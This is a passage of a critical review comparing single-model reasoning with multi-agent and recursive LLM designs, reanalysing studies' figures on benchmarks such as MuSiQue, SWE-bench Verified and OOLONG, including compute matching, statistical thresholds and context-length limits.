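Because Gemini's visible thinking stopped so early, Tran and Kiela wrote a second prompt for the single model. It asks the model to identify ambiguities in the question, propose at least two interpretations and choose the most likely one before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at the 10,000-token cap, the new prompt raised reported thinking from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens and accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%. Debate scored 35.4%, between the two single-model results.

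The same prompt lowered Qwen's score on MuSiQue from 27.1% to 24.8% and slightly shortened its thinking. On FRAMES with a 500-token cap, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 60.0% to 45.0%, perhaps because the extra analysis used up the few tokens available. One paragraph of instructions shifted the baseline by up to 15 points, several times the average gap between the single model and the sequential team.

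Tran and Kiela describe the single model as the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, that holds only if the longer-analysis version counts as the single model. Taking the better of two prompts gives the single model an advantage over the teams, which got only one prompt each. The standard prompt also told the model to be as succinct as possible, which may partly explain why it stopped thinking so soon.

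### Too little exploration and too much

Tran and Kiela read the models' thinking on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens to see why one design succeeded where the other failed. They checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text and counted the entities (people, places and so on) the reasoning passed through. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Outcome | Questions | Entities, single | Entities, sequential | Answer in thinking, single | Answer in thinking, sequential |
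|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sequential right | 72 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Only single right | 124 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 42.7% | 18.6% |
| Both right | 265 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Both wrong | 714 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 3.4% | 2.7% |

They conclude that the single model fails by exploring too little, while the sequential team explores too much and drifts away from the question. Both also sometimes reach the right answer but don't give it as their final answer. The single model did this on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right, and the team did it on 23 of the 124 that only the single model got right.

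The entity counts don't support this explanation very well. The team went through about twice as many entities as the single model in every row, including on the questions both got right, so the count does little to predict which design will win. Gemini also returns only summaries of its thinking, and a team that makes several calls returns several summaries, which may raise its count. With Qwen, whose thinking is visible in full, the difference nearly disappears. On the 60 questions that only the Qwen team got right, the single model covered 9.3 entities and the team 9.9. Drift may still be real, but showing it would take a closer reading of the chains.

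The counts in the second column are more informative. Both designs failed on the same 61% of questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same 69% with Qwen, and the right answer almost never came up in the thinking. The models probably didn't know one of the facts, and rearranging the calls can't fix that without access to a source. Each design also answered some questions that the other missed, so a perfect judge choosing between them would have scored 39.2% with Flash, compared with 33.1% for the single model. A second attempt by the single model might have produced some of that gain, but nobody ran one.

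### Rewording the questions

These tables cover 1,175 questions, which is also the number of four-hop questions in MuSiQue's training set. That set has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the questions. Tran and Kiela tested this by rewording them in two ways. A light version replaced stock phrases by rule, for example changing "When was" to "At what time was". A deep version had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each question completely while keeping its meaning and hops. The figures below are accuracy in per cent at 1,000 thinking tokens.

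| Model and design | Original | Light rewording | Deep rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single | 33.1 | 32.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sequential | 28.7 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, single | 26.0 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, sequential | 22.9 | 22.4 | 22.5 |

The single model stayed ahead in every version, by 2.5 to 6.0 points across this test and a repeat at 2,000 tokens, so the main result doesn't depend on how the questions are worded. Tran and Kiela take the pattern as a strong sign that the models had memorised or overfitted to the original questions. But a model that had memorised them should do worse after a complete rewrite, and here the models mostly did better. A likelier explanation is that the rewrite made the questions clearer, since crowd workers had put the originals together from separate single-hop questions and many are as awkward as the one about Napoleon.

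### The information argument

Tran and Kiela also argue that the single model should win in theory. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Mutual information, written I(Y; C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Here Y is the correct answer and C is everything available to the single model, including its earlier reasoning. The members of a team see only messages M, which somebody wrote on the basis of C. The inequality then gives

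I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Suppose the Napoleon question has four equally likely years as answers, so there are two bits of uncertainty. A context that settles the year provides both bits. If a summary of that context includes only that the city was in Austria, and this leaves two years possible, the summary provides one bit. The next call can't recover the second bit by reworking the summary, only by returning to the context.

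The same holds for error rates. Anyone who has the full context can write the same messages from it and apply the best rule for guessing the answer from those messages, so they will be right as often as someone who sees only the messages. The best rule for the full context is therefore at least as good as the best rule for the messages.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to an ideal reader that extracts everything it could from its text, and real models fall far short of that. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled PaLM 540B's score on grade-school maths problems, even though each problem already contains all the information needed to solve it. The model generates the chain from the question, so by the inequality the chain can't add information about the answer either. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to every further step of internal reasoning and concludes that longer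 chains cannot escape the bound. But if this argument ruled out a benefit from extra calls, it would also rule out the clear benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. A chain adds computation, and a second call can add it too.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formally distinguishes the information a message contains from the information a reader with limited computing power can use. An army that intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages has a lot of information about the enemy's plans in the usual mathematical sense, because unlimited computation would decrypt the messages, but it can't use that information in practice. If only usable information counts, processing can create information, and the data processing inequality no longer holds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for teams whose members all read the same prompt, but adds that it doesn't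 imply whether debate or self-consistency does better at equal tokens.

The inequality also compares the messages with the particular context they came from, which the single model in the experiment never had. The team's messages came from its own calls, which may have recalled facts that the single chain missed, so the theorem doesn't determine which of the two should do better. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) finds that models can have trouble using even messages that contain everything they need, and recommends evaluating what a message contains together with how well the model uses it and how much computation that takes.

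Tran and Kiela state their main assumption, that the single model uses its context perfectly. If it doesn't, its effective context is a degraded copy of C. The inequality places both this copy and the team's messages below C but doesn't determine which of the two is higher. A team could therefore outperform the single model, and Tran and Kiela tested when this happens.

### Damaging the model's reasoning

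The experiment used Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. The model wrote its thinking, a program damaged that text, and the model then answered from the damaged version. The paper's main text describes this as damage to the context, but according to the procedure in its appendix, the program altered only the thinking. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the program replaced some of the text with a mask symbol or with random tokens.

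| Damage | Single | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% masked | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| 50% masked | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 30% random tokens | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% random tokens | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% random tokens | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The sequential team overtook the single model at the heaviest level of both kinds of damage. It scored lower than the single model when the program deleted 70% of the words (21.5% against 22.9%) or inserted 30 irrelevant sentences (23.3% against 25.6%). Tran and Kiela conclude that teams help most when one line of reasoning has trouble telling relevant from misleading information, because a series of steps can filter and stabilise it.

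The crossover rests on small differences. The two designs disagreed on 156 of the 1,175 questions in the undamaged run. If they disagreed about as often in the damaged runs, the standard error of the difference is roughly one point. The team's 1.1-point lead under masking could easily be chance, but its 2.5-point lead under random tokens probably isn't.

The team's score also hardly moved, from 22.9% with no damage to 22.5% with 70% random tokens, which suggests that it was getting little from its thinking. The program didn't damage the messages between calls, so the team could still pass clean text from one call to the next, while the single model had no undamaged channel. With a cap of 100 tokens and no damage, Qwen scored 20.0% alone and 22.0% as a sequential team, almost the same as its scores with 70% random tokens. Heavy damage may therefore have the same effect as removing the thinking,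 in which case the team wins for the same reason as at the smallest budget, because it can write things down outside its thinking. The experiment would have to damage the messages too to separate this explanation from filtering.

In real use, reasoning usually deteriorates because the context keeps growing, not because somebody scrambles it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this case. Each step of a task is more likely to fail as the context gets longer. A fresh call starts with a short context, but every handoff loses some information. The paper's example, which uses made-up but plausible values, is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. A fresh agent fails about 1% of its steps, and each handoff adds about 2 percentage points. For an agent that carries its whole history, the failure rate per step reaches 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19%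 at the hundredth. With these values, using a new agent for every step is worse for short ledgers and starts to do better at about 22 transactions. If the failure rate didn't rise with context length, handoffs would never help, which is the case that Tran and Kiela's theorem describes.

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a ledger task. They measured how quickly one agent's accuracy fell and how much each handoff hurt performance, and used these measurements to predict that agents taking five steps each would overtake a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. The divided system won at all three depths they tested (20, 50 and 100), and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. Because they tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, the results don't show where the divided system starts to win.

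## One agent against several on tasks with tools

Most of the comparisons so far scored the text a model wrote in answer to a question, but many practical tasks also require the model to take actions. To fix a bug in a software project, for example, a model has to open files it hasn't seen, change them, run the tests and read the results. It does this with tools, which are functions that a program runs for it, such as a web search, a shell command or a file editor. The model writes a request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

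Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe these tasks as ones where the model must interact with an environment over many steps, find some of the information it needs along the way, and adjust its plan as results come in. Even a single agent therefore calls the model many times, so the baseline is a loop with one continuous history instead of a single call.

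Extra attempts also use more tokens, because each one repeats the searches and rereads the results. Simhadri (2026) measured this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* On HotpotQA, one run of the agent scored 38.3% and used about 9,200 tokens per question, while a vote over three runs scored 44.4% and used 27,800. On FEVER, where the agent checks claims against Wikipedia, the vote also tripled token use but gained only 1.1 points, well within the variation between repeated experiments.

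A method that needs less compute adds one call that reviews the finished run and may rewrite the answer. It gained 10.2 points on GSM8K for 28% more tokens, but only 0.9 points on HotpotQA for 35% more. The reviewing call couldn't search again, so it couldn't repair a run that had missed the evidence. The GSM8K gain is probably inflated, because the agent scored only 75.7% before the review, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.6% when given only the question in Pushkin and colleagues' tests.

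### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, each a combination of model, design and benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The five designs were:

- Single: one agent in one loop.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator hands out work to three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
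- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send one another a limited number of messages.

All designs used the same task prompts and tools. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. Figures marked "about" come from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
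| Finance Agent | questions for a junior analyst | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Workbench | email, calendar and other office work | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across websites | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line jobs | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

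The best team did much better than a single agent on one benchmark, much worse on another and about the same on the other four. The independent design came last on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench.

Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to whether the task splits into parts. A finance question about a merger divides easily. One agent can read the news and regulatory coverage, another the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent works through these sources one after another and tends to stop before it has covered them all.

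In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the item. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Tran and Kiela found a milder loss of the same kind when they split multi-hop questions into steps.

Splitting the work also helps only if the agents combine what they have, and the five debaters in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's split-evidence experiment rarely did. They were right 18.2% of the time and used 23,604 tokens, while one call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777. Every agent mentioned all the facts that only it had been given in just 6% of cases. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so stronger models may share more.

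### Percentages on a low baseline

Kim and colleagues' headline range runs from +80.8% on Finance Agent to −70.0% on PlanCraft. These are changes relative to the single agent's score:

(63.1 − 34.9) / 34.9 = +80.8%
(17.0 − 56.8) / 56.8 = −70.0%

The gain is 28.2 percentage points and the loss is 39.8, so the loss is larger. If the single agent had started at 56.8% on the finance questions, the same 28.2 points would have been a relative gain of 50%.

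The same improvement is a larger percentage gain when the single agent's score is low. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in its best team, a relative gain of 600%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from that benchmark, so the model went from one solved task to seven. In a later test on BrowseComp-Plus, the best GPT-5.2 team and the best Gemini 3.0 Flash team each scored 48%. Alone, GPT-5.2 scored 45% and Gemini 34%, so the relative gains were 6.7% and 41.2%. A reader who saw only the relative gains might conclude that Gemini works much better in teams.

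### Was the compute equal?

Kim and colleagues state that they gave every design the same budget of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average, and matched the total number of iterations. However, the iteration limits and turn counts they report differ widely between designs. The appendix caps the single agent at 10 iterations. The decentralised team has three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round, so up to 27, and the centralised team has up to 45, not counting the orchestrator. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the decentralised team 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3.

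Token use also differed. The single agent and the centralised team succeeded almost equally often over all benchmarks (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the study as matched on iterations only, and even that seems to overstate how well it was matched.

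This imbalance favours the teams, so it makes the single agent's wins more convincing, as on PlanCraft, where the teams lost despite doing far more work. It also weakens the finance result, because nobody tested a single agent with 27 or 45 iterations, or a vote over several single agents. The independent team, whose members never exchanged a message, gained 57% on Finance Agent. About seven-tenths of the centralised team's gain therefore came without coordination, and some of it may reflect more searching.

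Developers' own systems can use even more tokens. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 15 times as many tokens for its multi-agent research system, but don't say what Anthropic compared the system with.

Coordination overhead also grows faster than team size. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns rise with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, which would mean about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for reasoning. But in their test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven. The growth rate may also be unstable. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, two sessions with the same set-up gave scaling exponents of 1.76 and 2.44 on one task, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

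### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known rule is that adding agents stops paying once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 scores. One term is team size, with a coefficient of 0.040. Another is team size multiplied by the single agent's score, with a coefficient of −0.236. A larger team therefore changes the predicted score in proportion to

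0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that point more agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

The break-even point is imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exact, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

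Kim and colleagues also call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because a coefficient with a p-value of 0.004 survived a check that accounts for having only six benchmarks. That coefficient is for the single agent's score on its own, and its positive sign shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The saturation coefficient, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.105 in the same check.

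The individual scores give better evidence. Kim and colleagues compared each model's single agent with the best of its four teams on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and they report that the rule held in 94% of cases. Using the best of four teams makes the lower half of the rule too easy to confirm. If all five designs had the same 30% chance on each of 20 tasks, the best team would still beat the single agent about 75% of the time by luck.

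Above the threshold, the best team won in only one of nine cases, even though the same luck should help teams there. Averaged over all four teams, instead of taking the best, teams scored 13.6 points below the single agent where it solved 45% or more, and 7.2 points above it where it solved less. Most of that gain comes from two weak models on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are somewhat exaggerated, because a single agent that got lucky is more likely to score above the threshold. The evidence that teams do worse than a strong agent is therefore better than the evidence that they improve on a weak one.

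The later paper *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a team didn't help even below the 45% threshold. It tested agents that serve customers under a written policy, and the single agent was the better choice at every level of ability, at a fraction of the cost. The user reveals information turn by turn, so a team can't divide the task in advance. However, only two of the test's settings were clearly below 45%, and the team was handicapped because its planning agent couldn't see the tools' specifications. The team also carried out only 25% of the planning agent's orders to change data as issued.

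The effect also varies between models of similar strength. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models write programs and prove them correct. Splitting the work into subgoals did better than a sequential agent when both used Gemini 3, but worse when both used GPT-5 or either of two Claude 4.5 models.

### Errors 17 times as large?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that central checking limits this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 is a "trace-level" measure, an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra work their coordination failures caused, and not a ratio of failure rates. The independent team failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%, and the centralised team failed on almost exactly as many as the single agent.

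The ordering still makes sense, because an independent team passes each member's mistakes into the final output, while an orchestrator can catch some. In the logs, agents overlooked something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of single-agent runs and 8.3% of centralised ones. Coordination also adds errors, such as misread messages, at a rate of 1.8% in the centralised design and 12.4% in the hybrid. But the amplification factor did not help predict success once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658).

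### A modest fit

The regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the 16 further terms, most of which describe coordination, added 0.013.

Tool count is a particularly weak basis for a general rule, because there are only six benchmarks and each has a fixed set of tools. Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools, but that pattern, too, was no longer significant after they allowed for the small number of benchmarks. Workbench, which has the most tools (16), was also one of the three benchmarks where the best team gained more than a point.

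The study also reports that the formula picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for a random choice, but those configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the formula. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it chose the hybrid every time and predicted a score of 56%. The hybrid scored between 39% and 44%, and with each model either a centralised or a decentralised team scored higher. The study's raw scores are more useful than its formula.

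### One model in every role

When every member of a team is the same model, they differ only in their instructions, their tools and the text they read. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) examines whether one agent could play all the roles. Its program keeps a single conversation. When it is the reviewer's turn, for example, the program adds the reviewer's instructions to the end, and the same model answers with the earlier conversation still in its context.

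There is a proof that a single agent can give the same results as a team, provided that each step reads the same text in both cases and the tools behave predictably. In real teams, each agent usually sees only part of the history, so the proof doesn't cover the case where separate contexts might matter.

The single conversation can take less compute because of caching. If a conversation grows by 1,000 tokens at each of ten steps, the model's inputs total 55,000 tokens, but a server that has stored its intermediate results for the earlier text has to process only the 10,000 new ones. Separate agents whose prompts start with different instructions can't share as much of this stored work.

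The researchers used GPT-4o mini to test two workflows designed by search programs on six benchmarks of code, mathematics and question answering. One workflow came from AFlow, an earlier program, and the other from OneFlow, their own. The table shows averages and totals across the six benchmarks.

| Workflow | Average score, team | Average score, one agent | Total cost, team | Total cost, one agent |
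|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9 | 77.7 | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0 | 79.4 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

The only substantial loss was 3.7 points, for AFlow on HotpotQA. On TravelPlanner, the study's only benchmark that requires tools, one agent also matched the team's success rate at a lower cost.

The savings are estimates that count each token in the finished conversation once, as if rereading cached text were free and not just cheaper. When Qwen3-8B ran with a real cache on a set of coding problems, the single agent took 53.5 seconds per problem with AFlow and the team took 55.0. With OneFlow, the single agent took 4.8 seconds and the team took 4.3. The cache made up for the longer history but saved hardly any time. A single conversation also can't run its roles in parallel.

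The study's comparison with self-consistency is uninformative because every method ran at temperature zero, which makes the five samples nearly identical. Their vote scored 37.7% on competition mathematics, 13 points below a single chain of thought. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a team made up of copies of one model should have to beat a baseline of a single agent given the same sequence of instructions.

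### Training the team

Teams of models might do better if their members learned to work together. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* by using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in three workflows. In the first, an evaluator sends answers back to a generator for revision. In the second, three voters answer and an aggregator decides. In the third, an orchestrator plans, three workers write solutions and another model call combines them. The tasks were mathematics and code without tools, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

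Each role in the workflows had its own trained weights, which usually worked better than sharing one set. The comparison also included a single model trained alone on the same tasks and given several kinds of extra compute. The table shows percentage accuracy on the mathematics problems and the number of tokens the largest model generated per problem.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Tokens, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
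| Single model, one answer | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 | 2,900 |
| Single model, vote over three answers | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 | 8,800 |
| Single model, one longer answer | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 | 3,600 |
| Generator and evaluator | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 7,600 |
| Voters and aggregator | 28.5 | 50.9 | 68.1 | 8,100 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 36.0 | 55.5 | 67.9 | 9,200 |

Most of the trained workflows compared well with one answer from the single model, but only the generator and evaluator workflow beat a vote over three answers. Its lead shrank from 2.6 points for the smallest model to 1.2 for the largest. The trained voters always scored lower than the plain vote, although both use three answers. Zeng and colleagues also put the model trained on its own into every role of each workflow. It matched or beat the voting and orchestrator workflows trained as teams, so training them as teams had not helped.

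Together, the generator and evaluator mostly learned to work around the limit of 5,120 tokens per answer. The evaluator learned to send back answers that were cut off, and the generator learned to finish them on the next turn. For the two larger models, a fixed rule that retried every cut-off answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator. When its limit was raised to 15,360 tokens, as much as three turns allow, the single 4B model scored 76.3% and used less than half as many tokens as the pair.

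Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once and chose its best checkpoint using the same problems they used to score it. After they corrected for this selection, the pair led the strongest single-model control by 3.2 points at 0.6B and 2.1 at 1.7B, and trailed it by 1.1 at 4B.

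## Recursion and decomposition when a task exceeds one context

The best-performing pair of models in Zeng and colleagues' study had mostly learned to get around a limit on answer length. The case for multi-pass schemes is strongest under limits of this kind. A single chain has to fit the question, the intermediate steps and the answer into one context window, so it fails on a long enough task however well it reasons.

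### Too long to fit, or too long to read well

GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens at once, but a question with 1,000 documents to search can reach 11 million tokens. Models also handle long inputs poorly before they reach the limit, a problem known as context rot. According to *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), even models with extended windows improve only modestly on realistic tasks once the input passes a certain length.

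How soon this happens depends on the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested GPT-5 on inputs of growing length with three tasks:

- Finding one phrase hidden in unrelated text, where the amount of relevant material stays the same however long the text is.
- OOLONG, a long list of general-knowledge questions. The model has to judge what type of answer each question calls for, such as a place or a number, and then say, for example, which of two types is more common. The work grows in proportion to the list.
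- OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for every pair of users who both asked certain types of question. The work grows with the square of the list. A 32,000-token list with 787 entries contains about 309,000 pairs of entries.

GPT-5 kept finding the hidden phrase, but its accuracy on OOLONG fell as the lists grew, and fell sooner on OOLONG-Pairs. It scored 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs with 32,000-token lists, which fill about an eighth of its context window.

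### Holding the prompt in a variable

The usual remedy is compaction, where the model summarises its context whenever it fills up. This works if the model can safely forget some details, which isn't the case when almost every line affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed recursive language models, which keep the prompt out of the context altogether:

1. A program opens a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. It tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to reach it.
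2. The model writes code to inspect the text, for example by printing a few lines or searching for a word. The program runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output.
3. The code can also call a model on any piece of the text, inside a loop if necessary, and store the replies in new variables.
4. These steps repeat until the model gives a final answer, which may be the content of a variable. The answer can therefore be longer than anything the model could write in one context.

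For one question, GPT-5 was given 8.3 million tokens of documents and asked who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town's festival named after a fish stew. It guessed from its own knowledge which stew and region this might be, then searched the documents for those names. It found a promising snippet in one document and called a second model on that document, which returned a name. Two more calls confirmed the name. The run cost about 8 cents.

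Zhang and colleagues varied how deep the calls could go. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls, and at greater depths the models it calls can open their own Python sessions.

### Scores against the baselines

The main tests used OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs, CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus has multi-hop questions with 1,000 documents each. The table gives scores in per cent and the average cost per question, where known. All methods used GPT-5 except Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1.

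| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| One plain call | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
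| Claude Code, prompt in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

CodeAct is an agent that can run code and call other models, but it starts with the whole prompt in its context. OpenCode is a coding agent similar to Claude Code.

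Zhang and colleagues summarise the depth-1 results as median relative gains of 26% over compaction, 130% over CodeAct with sub-calls and 13% over Claude Code. The 13% is the median across four benchmarks, on which the recursive model scored 1.00, 1.09, 1.17 and 8.9 times as high as Claude Code. Claude Code also used a different underlying model. OpenCode is a better control because it used GPT-5 and had the prompt in a file, but they leave it out of the summary. The same calculation gives a median gain of about 2% over OpenCode.

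Most of the improvement over a plain call on the first two benchmarks therefore comes from moving the prompt out of the context and letting the model search it with code. Recursion matters more when the model has to understand nearly every line. Without sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 36% on OOLONG, which was worse than with a plain call, and adding sub-calls raised its score to 56%. Zhang and colleagues observed that models without sub-calls fell back on keyword rules. On OOLONG-Pairs, each extra level of recursion helped, although that test has only 20 questions.

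The coding agents did badly on OOLONG-Pairs, even compared with the recursive model at depth 0, which also has no sub-calls. One likely reason is that the answers can be long. For one question, a program written by the open model Qwen3-Coder found 131 matching users, who form 8,515 pairs. A recursive model can return that list as a variable, but a coding agent normally has to write it out.

### What the comparison held equal

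Zhang and colleagues describe the costs as comparable, but at depth 1 the recursive model cost slightly less than a plain call on CodeQA, twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs and three times as much on OOLONG. A vote over three plain calls would have cost about as much as the recursive model on OOLONG, where answers are easy to count, but nobody tried this. Voting would hardly have helped on OOLONG-Pairs, where plain calls scored 0.1%.

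Costs also varied widely between runs. The median recursive run cost less than the median plain call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to reach an answer raised the mean. Some of the savings come from using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. The compaction baseline used the even cheaper GPT-5-nano to write summaries and GPT-5 only for the final answer. It might have scored higher with a stronger summariser.

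Tools also differed on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems with many dependent steps, where a plain GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% and a recursive version that could run code solved 50.6%. The recursive version gained in chess (36.6% to 93.0%), logic (53.6% to 86.7%) and chemistry (37.0% to 50.0%), but fell in mathematics (26.0% to 5.6%) and computer science (40.4% to 11.0%). When the researchers added hints on how to split up the problems, it beat the plain model in all five fields and reached 65.6% overall. They did not test a single GPT-5.2 agent with Python and the same hints.

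Two later studies give mixed evidence on how far the gains carry over. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) replaced the sub-calls with full coding agents that have their own tools. With GPT-5, this scored 81.36% on 199 OOLONG questions, compared with a published 71.75% for OpenAI's Codex agent. *Context Language Models* (2026), which proposes a rival way of managing context, tested several methods under the same 32,000-token limit on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. On BrowseComp-Plus, Codex-style summarisation was the strongest existing method, ahead of the recursive model. That reverses the order in the table above, so the advantage over compaction probably depends on the model and on how well the compaction works.

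### Deeper recursion in a reproduction

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper used one level of recursion and suggested deeper levels as future work. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Wang tried two levels with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Task | Method | DeepSeek v3.2 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrase | Plain call | 100.0 | 100.0 |
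| | Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| | Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | Plain call | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| | Depth 1 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| | Depth 2 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Recursion lowered every score except DeepSeek's on OOLONG, which was 0% without recursion. Wang's debugging notes attribute that 0% to formatting, because DeepSeek had found the answers but written long explanations instead of the required short form. Wang nevertheless presents the increase as a large gain for models that fail on long inputs. Kimi K2, which had a working baseline, scored 27 points lower with recursion.

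The logs contain several kinds of failure. DeepSeek, asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. Kimi returned a line of code instead of the number the code would have printed. In another run, DeepSeek spent 12 minutes rechecking labels it had already assigned. DeepSeek's average time per question on the hidden-phrase task rose from 3.6 seconds for a plain call to 89.3 seconds at recursion depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

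Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drop from 42.1% to 33.7% amounts to less than two questions. The drop on the hidden phrase, from 20 correct answers to 14, is harder to attribute to chance. The OOLONG inputs were at most about 65,000 tokens long, and Kimi's 86.6% shows that a plain call could handle them, so the result is little evidence about inputs that don't fit in one context.

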